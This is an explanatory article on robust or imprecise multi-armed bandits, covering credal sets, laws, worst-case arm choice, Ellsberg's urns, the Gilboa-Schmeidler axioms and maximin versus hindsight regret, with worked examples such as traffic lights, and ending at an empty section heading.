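# Infra-bandits: learning which action to take when each action's outcome distribution is only known to lie in a set

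## What is a bandit problem in which each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a chooser repeatedly picks among actions and has to learn their payoffs by trying them. An infra-bandit, also called an imprecise bandit or robust bandit, is a version in which the chooser's hypotheses are deliberately incomplete. An ordinary hypothesis gives each action one probability distribution over results, whereas an infra-bandit hypothesis gives each action a set of distributions, and the results of any round may come from any member of that set. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher now at the Technion in Haifa, introduced this version in 2024. It belongs to learning theory, the field that studies what an algorithm can provably learn from data and how fast.

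### The two classical bandit problems

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits" in American slang. A gambler in front of a row of them must decide which to play next. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the mathematics to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor must decide which of several treatments to give the next patient. The actions are still called arms.

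*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes a bird with three levers to step on. Each lever has a fixed probability of releasing seeds, which the bird doesn't know, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the bird knew them, it would step on the third lever every time and expect 600 helpings in 1,000 rounds. Since it doesn't, it has to use some rounds to learn about the levers. If it tests too little and the third lever fails on the first few tries, it may settle on the second and get about 100 fewer helpings per 1,000 rounds. If it tests too much, it keeps trying the first lever long after the results have shown that lever to be poor. Every bandit algorithm has to make this trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

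The bird's problem is a stochastic bandit with k arms and T rounds. Each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards, and every pull is an independent draw from it. This form is manageable because the learner can trust averages. Slivkins (2019) shows in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, an arm's average reward after n pulls is almost certainly within √(2 log T / n) of its true mean, a bound that shrinks as n grows.

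The standard bandit problem assumes that each arm's outcome distribution never changes, but in practice it can. Slivkins calls it an idealization to treat each new patient in a medical trial as an independent draw from a fixed population. Patients change with the season, readers tire of a headline, and drivers learn which junctions to avoid. The learner's own earlier choices cause some of these changes.

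The adversarial bandit drops the assumption altogether. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payoff in each round at will, possibly maliciously and possibly after watching how the gambler plays. While the learner picks an arm, the adversary assigns each arm a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner then sees only the reward of the arm it picked. The learner can still be guaranteed to do almost as well as the best single arm would have done.

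When rewards are arbitrary, as in the adversarial setting, a result on one arm carries no information about any other. The known guarantees therefore need either a limited number of arms or some regular dependence of reward on the arm, such as a linear one, as Kosoy (2025) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Kosoy's main example of a problem that fits neither classical form is controlling a city's traffic lights. Each day an algorithm sets the duration of each light and then measures the traffic. The result doesn't follow a fixed distribution, because it depends on events around town and on habits that drivers formed under earlier settings. There are also infinitely many possible settings, and a small change in timing can tip traffic from one route to another, so the problem lacks the regularity that the adversarial theory needs.

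Still, a city's traffic has some regularity. The number of people who want to go out on a Saturday may be fairly steady even if nobody can predict where they will go. A robust bandit lets the learner state this regularity as a hypothesis without specifying the rest.

### Sets of distributions

If we know only that a coin's chance of heads, p, is at most 1/4, then its distribution over heads and tails could be any of those with p in the interval [0, 1/4]. These distributions form a credal set, which is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) credit the term to Levi, who used it for sets that represent a belief, and the general theory around such sets, called imprecise probability, to Walley.

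"Closed" means that the set includes its own limits, here the endpoints 0 and 1/4. The set must be closed so that a worst case exists. If the endpoint 0 were missing, a bet on heads would have possible expected payoffs arbitrarily close to zero, but no lowest one.

"Convex" means that the set includes every mixture of its members. The interval [0, 1/4] is convex. The union of [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1] is not, because an even mixture of p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 is p = 1/2, which lies in the gap. Someone might hold this second set of beliefs about a coin if they knew it was strongly biased but not which way. Filling the gap doesn't change the worst-case expected reward, because the expected reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected rewards. If one distribution yields 0.3 and another 0.7, their even mixture yields 0.5, and no mixture of the two can yield less than 0.3. An opponent restricted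 to the original set could also produce p = 1/2 by tossing a fair coin to choose between p = 1/4 and p = 3/4.

(Someone who believes that the coin has one of the two biases *permanently* should not put both into one set at all. That person has two hypotheses, [0, 1/4] and [3/4, 1], and a few dozen tosses will usually tell them apart.)

A credal set can lead to different decisions than a prior, which is a probability distribution over the set's members. Under a uniform prior over [0, 1/4], the chance of heads on the next toss is 1/8. A ticket that costs 0.10 and pays 1 on heads then has an expected profit of 0.025, so a Bayesian buys it. A cautious bettor with the credal set [0, 1/4] looks at the worst member, p = 0, under which the ticket loses its whole price, and declines. The two can also differ in the long run. A prior over p treats p as unknown but constant, so the share of heads converges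 to p. A credal set also allows p to vary within the interval from toss to toss, in which case the share of heads may never converge, and the only guarantee is that it cannot stay noticeably above 1/4.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy argued that even a prior over all the ways p might change could not capture the same thing as a set of distributions. One example is the hypothesis that every second bit in an endless sequence is zero. As a convex set, this hypothesis contains every distribution that gives those zeros probability one, and it leaves the other bits unconstrained. Any prior over the set reduces to a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the unconstrained bits as well. A learner with limited computing power can only use probabilities it can compute. If a more complicated process generates the unconstrained bits, the learner ends up making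 confident, wrong predictions about bits it had no need to predict.

### Laws and the order of play

The learner in a robust bandit starts with a class H of hypotheses called laws. A law h assigns to each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. An outcome y is whatever the learner observes after it acts, and it can contain much more information than a payoff. The reward r(x,y) is a known function of the arm and the outcome.

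Kosoy and Pathak set the problem out as a game between the learner and an adversary, here called nature. Before the first round, nature fixes one law h in H as the true one. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward function, the class H and the number of rounds T, but it does not know which law nature has fixed. Each round t then goes like this:

1. The learner picks an arm x_t.
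2. Nature picks a distribution P_t from the set h(x_t).
3. Chance draws an outcome y_t from P_t, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x_t, y_t).

The sets stay the same for the whole game, but nature's choice within a set can change in every round and can depend on everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy (2025) stress in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that nature need not follow any fixed assignment of distributions to arms.

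Suppose the bird faces two new levers. Under the true law, the first delivers seeds with a fixed probability of 0.2, and the second with a probability that can vary within [0, 1/4]. Nature may set the second lever's probability to 1/4 for the first 500 times the bird steps on it, and to 0 from then on. After those 500 steps the second lever has the better record, at roughly 0.25 against 0.2, but that record doesn't predict what the next step will deliver. A bird that knew the law could count on an expected reward of 0.2 from the first lever and 0 from the second. An arm's guaranteed value is the lowest expected reward that its set of distributions allows, and a learner in a robust bandit aims to earn, on average, at least the highest guaranteed value of any arm.

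Nature moves after the learner and responds only to the arm that the learner picked. In an adversarial bandit, every arm has a reward in every round, whereas in a robust bandit the arms that the learner passed over have no rewards. For this reason, Kosoy counts stochastic bandits as a special case of the framework but not classical adversarial ones. The difference also affects which benchmarks make sense for judging the learner.

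Kosoy treats nature, the adversary, as a metaphor for whatever in the source of the data is too hard to model. In most applications no real agent plays this role, but Appel and Kosoy suggest one where real agents do, an AI system that manages a stock portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour to profit at its expense.

Kosoy illustrates a law with a toy version of the traffic problem. A town has one road from a residential district to the beach, another from the same district to the cinema, and a through road that crosses both. An arm is a choice of light durations at the two crossings. An outcome is the number of trips on each road, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward is minus the total time that drivers spend at red lights. A driver meets a red light with a probability equal to the fraction of the cycle that is red, and then waits, on average, half the length of the red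 phase.

The law's two unknown constants are the expected traffic on the through road and the expected total number of residents who go out to the beach or the cinema. The law doesn't specify how residents split between the two destinations, because the weather, the films showing and the light settings may all influence the split. So each credal set contains every distribution of traffic with these two averages.

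Suppose both crossings have a 60-second cycle, with 20 seconds of red for beach traffic and 40 for cinema traffic. The expected wait is then 20²/120, or about 3.3 seconds, for a driver going to the beach, and 40²/120, or about 13.3 seconds, for one going to the cinema. On a sunny day when everybody swims, the residents wait a quarter as long in total as on a rainy day when everybody goes to a film, even though the arm and the true law are the same. This variation need not come from a fixed distribution, since next month's weather and films are not independent draws.

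In this example the credal set is the same for every arm, and only the reward depends on the lights. In another of Kosoy's examples, the set varies with the arm. A doctor prescribes monthly doses of several drugs to a patient with three symptoms. The probability of the first symptom is a known function of the doses plus a second known function multiplied by a constant specific to the patient. The second symptom depends on the patient's history in poorly understood ways, so the law places no restriction on it. The probability of the third symptom, given each combination of the other two, has a formula like the first's.

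If each h(x) contains exactly one distribution, nature has no choice to make and the game is a stochastic bandit. Most of the theory, however, describes credal sets through mean outcomes, as the traffic example does. K_h(x) is the set of mean outcomes that the law h allows at arm x, and h(x) contains every distribution whose mean lies in K_h(x). If K_h(x) is a single point, nature can still choose any distribution with that mean, and can choose a different one each round. For an arm with mean reward 1/2, it can give a reward of exactly 1/2 in one round and a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability in the next.

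The result is almost a stochastic bandit. The rewards are no longer independent draws from one distribution, but their deviations from the mean still average out, because each deviation has expectation zero whatever came before it. The running sum of such deviations is called a martingale. According to Kosoy, the guarantees are only mildly weaker as a result, with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replacing Hoeffding's. Kosoy and Pathak use the same method to include the well-studied stochastic linear bandit, in which arms are vectors and the mean reward of arm x is θᵀx for an unknown vector θ. The outcome is the reward itself, and the law for θ allows only one mean for each arm, so K_h(x) = {θᵀx}.

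### Why settle for a partial description

In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Much of the theory of bandits and of reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the world, depends on it. Appel and Kosoy consider it unrealistic for any agent in the physical world. An exact description of the environment would need an astronomical number of states, and the world performs far more computation than the agent does, so the agent cannot work with a family of hypotheses rich enough to include such a description.

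Without realizability, how badly a learner does depends on the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers a learner who believes that a coin has some fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. The learner's forecast for heads is then (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable summary. If the coin instead produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about 2/3 to the face that just came up, and then sees only the other face for a run twice as long. The forecast for heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, however much data the learner gets.

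Other agents cause a further difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak give the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who both know the game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of that class may itself fall outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent she had ruled out. Kosoy told AXRP that an agent that has to reason about itself faces a similar problem, because it is too big to fit into its own space of hypotheses.

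The guarantees for robust bandits still depend on realizability, meaning that the learner's class must contain a true law. But a law can be true while being far from a complete description of the environment. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions describe the robot's own movements and the behaviour of crockery fairly well, but not the people in the house, who may react to the robot in ways that depend on what it did last week. A true law can use fixed distributions for the movements and crockery, and a set of distributions for the people.

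Several laws can therefore be true at once. For example, a coin whose chance of heads always stays within [0, 1/4] also stays within [0, 1/2]. The narrower law is more useful to the learner because it allows fewer possibilities, so its worst case is at least as good and often better. The law that allows every distribution at every arm is true of any environment, but it is useless because it guarantees only the worst possible reward.

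The case for the framework therefore depends on there being laws that are true, narrow enough to act on and simple enough to learn. Sceptics suspect that a law good enough for competent action in the real world would need nearly as much unmanageable detail as an exact model. Defenders answer that complicated environments tend to have some simple regularities, and that one can start from an intractable exact hypothesis and coarsen it until it becomes tractable. The traffic and patient examples can't settle this disagreement, because Kosoy made them up and stipulated the formulas. They show what a useful law would look like, but not how often such laws exist in the real world.

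### Origin and names

The robust bandit is the simplest piece of a larger theory called infra-Bayesianism. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted online in 2020 by Alexander Appel (under the screen name Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, launched the theory. A Bayesian has a prior over hypotheses, each of which is a probability distribution. Appel and Kosoy kept the prior but made each hypothesis a convex set of distributions, from which an imaginary opponent named Murphy picks the worst. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that the sets came from imprecise probability, which was already used in mathematical economics, and that the main novelty was connecting them with reinforcement learning. Both came to the subject through AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, because provable guarantees for an AI in the real world would have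 to hold without an exact model of that world.

In the full theory, the environment has a memory, so an action today can change what is possible tomorrow. Hypotheses can also be more general objects than sets of distributions. Appel and Kosoy needed this generality so that a learner who updates on new information would still agree with its earlier plans. A bandit has no such memory, because the same law applies in every round. Kosoy's May 2024 post *linear infra bayesian bandits* describes bandits as "stateless infra-Bayesian laws".

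That post announced a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which Kosoy (2024) first set out the framework. The thesis has the same title as the 2025 journal article, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Kosoy chose "imprecise" over "infra-Bayesian" because the guarantee holds for every law in the class, with no prior over the laws, and so is not Bayesian in any interesting sense. Appel and Kosoy began using "robust" in 2025, and Kosoy and Pathak kept it. Researchers already used that word for Markov decision processes (the standard model of an environment with states) in which an adversary picks each transition from a set.

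## How is the worst-case best arm chosen when the sets are known?

A learner that already knew the true law would have nothing left to learn, but it would still have to choose between arms whose outcome distributions could be any member of a set. Kosoy and Pathak have it choose by the worst case. In symbols, the guaranteed value of arm x under law h is

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_{y∼P}[r(x,y)]

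The maximin value of the law is the highest guaranteed value of any arm, V_h = max over x of v_h(x). An arm with guaranteed value V_h is a worst-case best arm, and if several arms tie, the learner may take any of them. Writers on imprecise probability call v_h(x) the "lower prevision" of the reward.

### Computing the guaranteed value

With finitely many outcomes, a distribution is a list of probabilities, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. An extreme point of a credal set is a member that is not a mixture of other members. For a coin whose chance of heads lies in [0, 1/4], the extreme points are 0 and 1/4. Every other member is a mixture of extreme points, and a mixture's expected reward is never below the lowest expected reward among the points mixed. The minimum over the whole set can therefore be found by checking only the extreme points. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement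 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to keep its software small, since the program has to store only extreme points.

A law often consists of a few linear conditions, such as "the best outcome has a probability of at least 0.3". The credal set is then a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, which are its extreme points. Finding the guaranteed value is a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities P(y), and the weights are the rewards r(x,y). The probabilities must be non-negative, add up to 1, and satisfy the law's conditions. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

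Suppose there are three arms and three possible outcomes, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The law specifies only that arm A gives reward 0 with probability 0.2, and only that arm B gives reward 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. For arm C, it specifies the exact probabilities of the three rewards, which are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

| Arm | Lowest expected reward | Highest expected reward | Even average over what is unknown |
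|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Arm A's set has two corners. The unassigned probability of 0.8 goes entirely to the middle outcome, for an expected reward of 0.4, or entirely to the best outcome, for 0.8. Arm B's set has four corners, because P(1) can be 0.3 or 0.6 and the remainder can go to either of the other outcomes. The expected rewards at these corners are 0.3, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.8. Arm C's set contains only one distribution.

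The maximin value is therefore 0.45, and arm C is the worst-case best arm. Someone who instead set P(1) for arm B to the midpoint of its range and split all the unassigned probability evenly would pick arm A, with a value of 0.6, and rank B second and C last.

You can also quickly check a guaranteed value without listing corners. Arm B's reward is never less than the payoff of a bet that pays 1 on the best outcome and 0 otherwise. That bet's expected payoff is at least 0.3, so arm B's expected reward is too. By linear programming theory, every polytope has a proof of this kind that gives the exact minimum.

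When a law restricts only the mean outcome and the reward is linear in the outcome, the calculation is simpler still, because v_h(x) is the lowest value of r(x,y) over the mean outcomes y in K_h(x). Kosoy extends this to rewards that are convex in the outcome. The average reward from outcomes that vary around a mean is then at least as high as the reward at the mean itself, so the worst case for any given mean is that every outcome equals it.

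In the traffic example from the previous section, suppose the expected number of residents' trips is 0.8 and the expected traffic on the through road is 0.4, in the same scaled units. Both crossings again have a 60-second cycle, with 20 seconds of red for beach traffic and 40 for cinema traffic. In the worst case every resident goes to the cinema, and the residents' total expected wait is 0.8 × 13.3, or about 10.7. Through traffic meets the opposite phases at both crossings and adds 0.4 × 16.7, or about 6.7, so the guaranteed value is about −17.3.

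If both lights are red for 30 seconds in each direction, the residents wait 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 wherever they go, the through traffic adds another 6, and the guaranteed value is −12. No other division of the two 60-second cycles gives a higher guaranteed value. Whenever one of the residents' red phases is longer than the other, the worst case is that everybody goes to the light with the longer one. Lengthening the shorter phase to match doesn't increase the residents' worst-case wait, and it shortens the wait for the through traffic. But if everybody goes to the beach on a sunny day, the value is −9.3 with the uneven lights and still −12 with the even ones.

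With only a few arms, the learner can solve a small minimisation problem for each to find its worst-case expected reward, then choose the arm with the highest. With infinitely many arms, it has to maximise that minimum over all of them. Kosoy and Pathak prove that this is NP-hard for some simply described laws, so there is probably no fast general method.

### The choice as a game against nature

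Kosoy also describes the problem as a repeated zero-sum game, in which nature loses whatever the learner gains. Nature moves after the learner, and its most damaging response to arm x leaves the learner with v_h(x). The learner's best move is therefore a worst-case best arm.

Over T rounds, a learner that knows the law can guarantee an expected total reward of exactly T × V_h by pulling the same worst-case best arm every time. It cannot guarantee more, because nature can always choose the pulled arm's worst distribution, which keeps the expected reward in each round at or below V_h however the learner uses the history.

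Past rewards should therefore not affect the choice once the law is known. Aryal and colleagues give the example of two arms that pay 1 with a probability that can change at every step, within [0.3, 0.7] for the first arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the second. Their agent always pulls the second arm, even if the first has been paying more. As with the bird's second lever, a good record doesn't predict the next result. Averaging evenly over each interval also favours the second arm, at 0.6 against 0.5. But a Bayesian who believed the probabilities were constant would switch to the first arm after enough good results from it.

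Unlike in many games, the learner can't improve its guarantee by choosing an arm at random, because nature sees which arm was drawn before it responds. Taking arm x with probability q(x) guarantees the average of the arms' guaranteed values, Σ q(x) v_h(x), which can't exceed the largest of them. For example, tossing a fair coin between arms A and C guarantees 0.425, less than the 0.45 from always taking C.

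Making nature commit before the draw changes this only if the same commitment applies to several arms. If nature can choose a separate distribution for each arm, it can choose the worst one for each, and randomising still gains nothing. Randomising can help when all the arms depend on the same unknown. In his 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg describes an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player names a colour and wins if a ball of that colour is drawn. Naming either colour guarantees nothing, because all the balls may be the other colour. But if the player tosses a fair coin to choose the colour after the urn is filled, the chance of winning is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever the share p of red balls, so randomising raises the guaranteed chance of winning from 0 to 1/2. Ellsberg mentions in a footnote that this might change people's choices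 if the experimenter allowed it.

If an opponent could fill the urn after seeing the coin, the guarantee would fall back to 0. A robust bandit uses this order of play. It is reasonable for drivers, who react to the lights, but more pessimistic than necessary for the weather, which doesn't. In such cases the guaranteed value is still a correct lower bound, but a learner that could randomise against a committed opponent might secure more.

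### The case for choosing by the worst case

The most direct argument for the rule is that, if the law is true, following it guarantees an expected reward of at least V_h in every round, and no other way of choosing guarantees more. A learner that picks arm A because its average is 0.6 is guaranteed an expected reward of only 0.4.

There is also evidence that thoughtful people choose this way in some situations. Another of Ellsberg's urns contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered a choice between $100 if they drew red and $100 if they drew black, most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on red. When yellow was added as a winning color to both bets, they preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No assignment of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second, since yellow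 wins either way, requires black to be more probable than red.

A credal set explains the pattern. Red has probability 1/3, black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The guaranteed chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red or yellow, and 2/3 for black or yellow. The worst-case rule therefore gives both popular choices, which are red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow.

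Those choices violate Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which a preference between two bets shouldn't depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both now win on yellow, yet the preference flips. Savage's axioms were the leading justification for always acting on a single probability distribution. Ellsberg reports that many people, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking the conflict over. Others, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. These were informal enquiries about imaginary bets. They show that reasonable people can want to violate the axioms, but Ellsberg leaves open whether doing so is wise.

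Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, supply axioms that such people could accept. Their objects of choice are acts, and an act specifies a lottery over prizes for each possible state of the world. Four of the six axioms are conventional:

- The person can rank all acts consistently.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps.
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
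- The person is not indifferent between everything.

The remaining two axioms replace Savage's principle. Under certainty-independence, mixing two acts with the same constant act (one that gives the same lottery in every state) never reverses the preference between them. The usual independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act, and Ellsberg's subjects violate it. An even mixture of the red bet and a bet on yellow is worth half of "red or yellow", and an even mixture of the black bet and the yellow bet is worth half of "black or yellow". Mixing in the yellow bet therefore reverses the subjects' preference, because it cancels the uncertainty about black. Certainty-independence allows this reversal because a bet on yellow is not constant.

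Under uncertainty aversion, the other new axiom, if a person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the red and black urn, an even mixture of the two bets wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person may prefer it. In a robust bandit, mixing arms has no such benefit, because nature sees which arm comes up. The axiom still holds there, since it requires only that mixing do no harm.

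Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms other than the one ruling out total indifference exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty closed convex set C of probability distributions that reproduce them as follows:

f is at least as good as g if and only if min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)]

The remaining axiom makes C unique. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 journal version has the same axioms and theorem, and Kosoy and Pathak cite it to support their rule.

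The theorem gives the worst-case rule some support, but it is limited. The theorem derives the set C from a person's preferences, so C may reflect temperament as well as information. The designer of a robust bandit instead starts with a set of distributions that the environment might produce, then chooses by the worst one. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for this second reading and connect it with the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for problems with no known prior. The axioms show that the rule is coherent, but they can't show that a particular set is the right one or that a person ought to be averse to uncertainty.

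### The charge of excessive pessimism

One objection to the rule is that it depends only on the worst case in each arm's set. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.05, while another gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.04 and 1. Under the rule, the agent chooses the first arm, although the second has a higher expected reward whenever its probability is above 0.05, which is about 99% of the range. In simulations by Aryal and colleagues where only one world in a hundred was dangerous, the cautious agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent.

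Ellsberg shared the complaint, although his urns are often cited in the rule's favour. He wrote that choosing by the worst case alone would "ignore entirely those probability judgments for which there is evidence". He also noticed that giving weight to the worst case favours the status quo, because people usually know the risks of what they already do better than the risks of something new. Arm C illustrates this, because it wins by having a complete description, even though its best case is 0.45.

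*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several other rules for the same kind of sets. One chooses the arm with the highest best-case value, which leaves arms A and B tied at 0.8. Maximality is more cautious and rejects an arm only if some other arm is better under every distribution that the law allows. E-admissibility keeps each arm that is best under at least one allowed distribution. Both of these rules use the whole set, but neither rejects any arm in the three-arm example, because C is best if A and B turn out badly, and either A or B can be best if things go well. A learner that has to pull one arm would still need another rule to choose among the three.

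Ellsberg's own proposal does give a single answer. The person forms a best estimate of the probabilities and a degree of confidence ρ in it, between 0 and 1, and then scores each option by

ρ × (expected reward under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (guaranteed value)

With the even averages as the best estimates, arm A scores 0.4 + 0.2ρ and arm C scores a constant 0.45. Arm A scores higher than C when ρ exceeds 1/4, and arm B scores lower than A for every ρ.

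Ellsberg's score equals the lowest expected reward in a smaller set, formed by moving every distribution in the original set a fraction ρ of the way towards the best estimate. With ρ = 1/2, arm A's expected reward ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.4 to 0.8, and A now ranks above C under the ordinary worst-case rule. A defender of the rule can therefore reply that the width of the set is a modelling choice, and that someone who finds the rule too cautious has probably chosen too wide a set.

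The strength of this reply depends on why the set is wide. If a modeller added extra distributions only to be safe, removing them is sensible. But a law in a robust bandit is also a factual claim about what nature can do in every round. If nature can hold arm A at 0.4, a learner that adopts the shrunken set will calculate a worst case of at least 0.5 for A, receive 0.4, and do worse than if it had stayed with C.

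The rule can account for a disaster being unlikely if someone can put an upper limit on its probability. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1, or 0 if there is an accident, and the chance of an accident is at most 1%. Its worst-case expected reward is then 0.99, so the rule prefers it to any safe arm with a lower reward. A credal set can't express a strong hunch that the worst case is improbable if nobody can say how improbable. The set doesn't give some members more weight than others, so the hunch affects the choice only if someone turns it into a limit, which may be wrong.

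A learner that doesn't know the law can put off this decision. It can treat the wide set and the narrow set as two separate laws, act on the narrow one, and discard it if arm A's average reward stays clearly below 0.5.

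## What is the learner's performance measured against?

A learner that knows the true law can guarantee an expected total reward of T × V_h. A learner that has to discover the law will usually earn less, because it spends some rounds on poor arms. Maximin regret is T × V_h minus this second learner's expected total reward.

### Maximin regret

For a true law h, Kosoy and Pathak define the regret over T rounds as

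R_T = T × V_h − E[r(x_1,y_1) + … + r(x_T,y_T)]

The expectation averages over the learner's and nature's random choices and the draw of the outcomes. R_T still depends on how nature behaves, so Appel and Kosoy take its maximum over all behaviours that the law allows. This maximum is never negative, because nature can always keep the expected reward at or below V_h.

In the three-arm example from the previous section, arm C always has an expected reward of 0.45, arm A has one between 0.4 and 0.8, and the maximin value is 0.45. The benchmark over 1,000 rounds is therefore 450. A learner that always pulls C has an expected total reward of 450, so its regret is zero. One that always pulls A has a regret of 50 in the worst case, where A's expected reward is 0.4 in every round. If A's expected reward were 0.8 in every round, the learner on C would miss out on 350, but its regret would still be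 zero because the benchmark would still be 450.

Only the learner's total counts, so a good spell can make up for a bad one. For example, the bird with a steady first lever at 0.2 and a second that drops from 0.25 to 0 after 500 rounds has a benchmark of 200 helpings in 1,000 rounds. If it stays on the second lever, it can expect 125 helpings, 75 too few. If it instead switches to the first lever once the second's average has dropped to 0.2, at around round 625, it can expect about 75 more helpings, which matches the benchmark.

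When every credal set contains a single distribution, V_h is the mean reward of the best arm, and maximin regret is the ordinary regret of a stochastic bandit.

A learner with low expected regret can still have an unlucky run. Kosoy therefore also defines δ-regret, for a small probability δ. It is the smallest number ρ ≥ 0 such that, whatever nature does within the law, the learner's actual total reward falls short of T × V_h by ρ or more with probability at most δ. Arm C gives a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the total from 1,000 pulls has a standard deviation of about 11. A learner that always pulls C has zero expected regret, but its δ-regret for δ = 0.05 is about 18.

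### The best arm in hindsight

Adversarial bandits have a more demanding benchmark. Write r_t(x) for the reward that nature assigns to arm x in round t. Hindsight regret is the gap between the best single arm's total and the learner's:

max over x of [r_1(x) + … + r_T(x)] − [r_1(x_1) + … + r_T(x_T)]

If arm A would have paid 0.8 in every round, the learner on C has an expected hindsight regret of 350.

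This formula needs a reward for every arm in every round. In a robust bandit, the arms the learner doesn't pull have no rewards, so Kosoy concludes that hindsight is not well defined. For example, a city can count the drivers who went to the beach under last Saturday's light settings, but it has no count for the settings it didn't use.

Assuming that nature follows a rule that also covers the arms not pulled would not fully repair the formula, because the rule may depend on history. The benchmark would then depend on an alternative history that nobody observed. For example, if a city had used other settings since January, its drivers would have different habits by June.

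Where both measures make sense, hindsight regret is at least as large as maximin regret. This is because the best fixed strategy does at least as well as the maximin strategy against nature's actual choices, and the maximin strategy earns at least the maximin value (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*). A learner with low hindsight regret therefore has low maximin regret, but low maximin regret does not guarantee low hindsight regret, as the learner on arm C shows.

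The main reason for accepting the weaker target is that the stronger one can be out of reach. Tian and colleagues study games played in episodes of L steps, where the moves of both players determine the next state. The learner sees the states and its rewards but not its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy treat such a game as a robust bandit by counting a complete plan for an episode as one arm and the course of the episode as its outcome, so that T is the number of episodes. Tian and colleagues prove that, for every L ≥ 2 and every T, there is a game in which any learner's hindsight regret is at least of the order of

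min{√(2^L × T), T}

This holds even though each step has at most two states, two moves for the learner and four for the opponent.

The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. A secret string of L bits stays the same in every episode. At each step the learner is in one of two states, and the correct move depends on that state and the next secret bit. A correct move leads to the state on the winning path, and a wrong move leads to the other state. The opponent redraws the winning path at random in every episode, so the next state looks like a coin toss whether the move was correct or not. The learner finds out nothing about the string until the reward at the end, which is high only if all L moves were correct. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with 2^L arms, one of which has a higher average reward than the rest. For L = 40 there are about a trillion combinations,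 and the learner's regret grows in proportion to T until the number of episodes is of that order.

The maximin benchmark doesn't require the learner to find the combination. The rules let the opponent change the combination at random in every episode, and no plan could then do better than a blind guess. The maximin value is therefore no higher than what a blind guess earns. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against this benchmark grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

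The impossibility result depends on decisions that run over many steps. Low hindsight regret is possible when there are only a few arms and no states, as in the rigged casino. For problems like the traffic lights, Kosoy presents the weaker target as necessary for any guarantee.

Several neighbouring problems also restrict the adversary or give the learner unusual feedback, but they use other benchmarks.

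| Setting | What the adversary can do | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust bandit | Pick any distribution from the pulled arm's credal set, which the learner doesn't know | Maximin value of the true law |
| Corrupted-reward bandit | Alter rewards drawn from fixed distributions, up to a total budget | Usually the arm with the best mean before the alterations |
| Partial monitoring | Choose outcomes that reach the learner as a signal, which may not reveal the reward | Best action for the true environment, or best fixed action in hindsight |
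| Smoothed adversary | Pick any distribution that is spread out enough, from a set the learner knows | Best hypothesis in hindsight |

Kosoy and Pathak point out that the distributions available to a smoothed adversary form a credal set, so that adversary is a special case of nature. The closest related work they mention is in supervised learning, where Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David study hypotheses that give each example a set of labels and compare their learner with one that knows the true hypothesis but not which label the adversary will pick from the set.

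### When several laws are true

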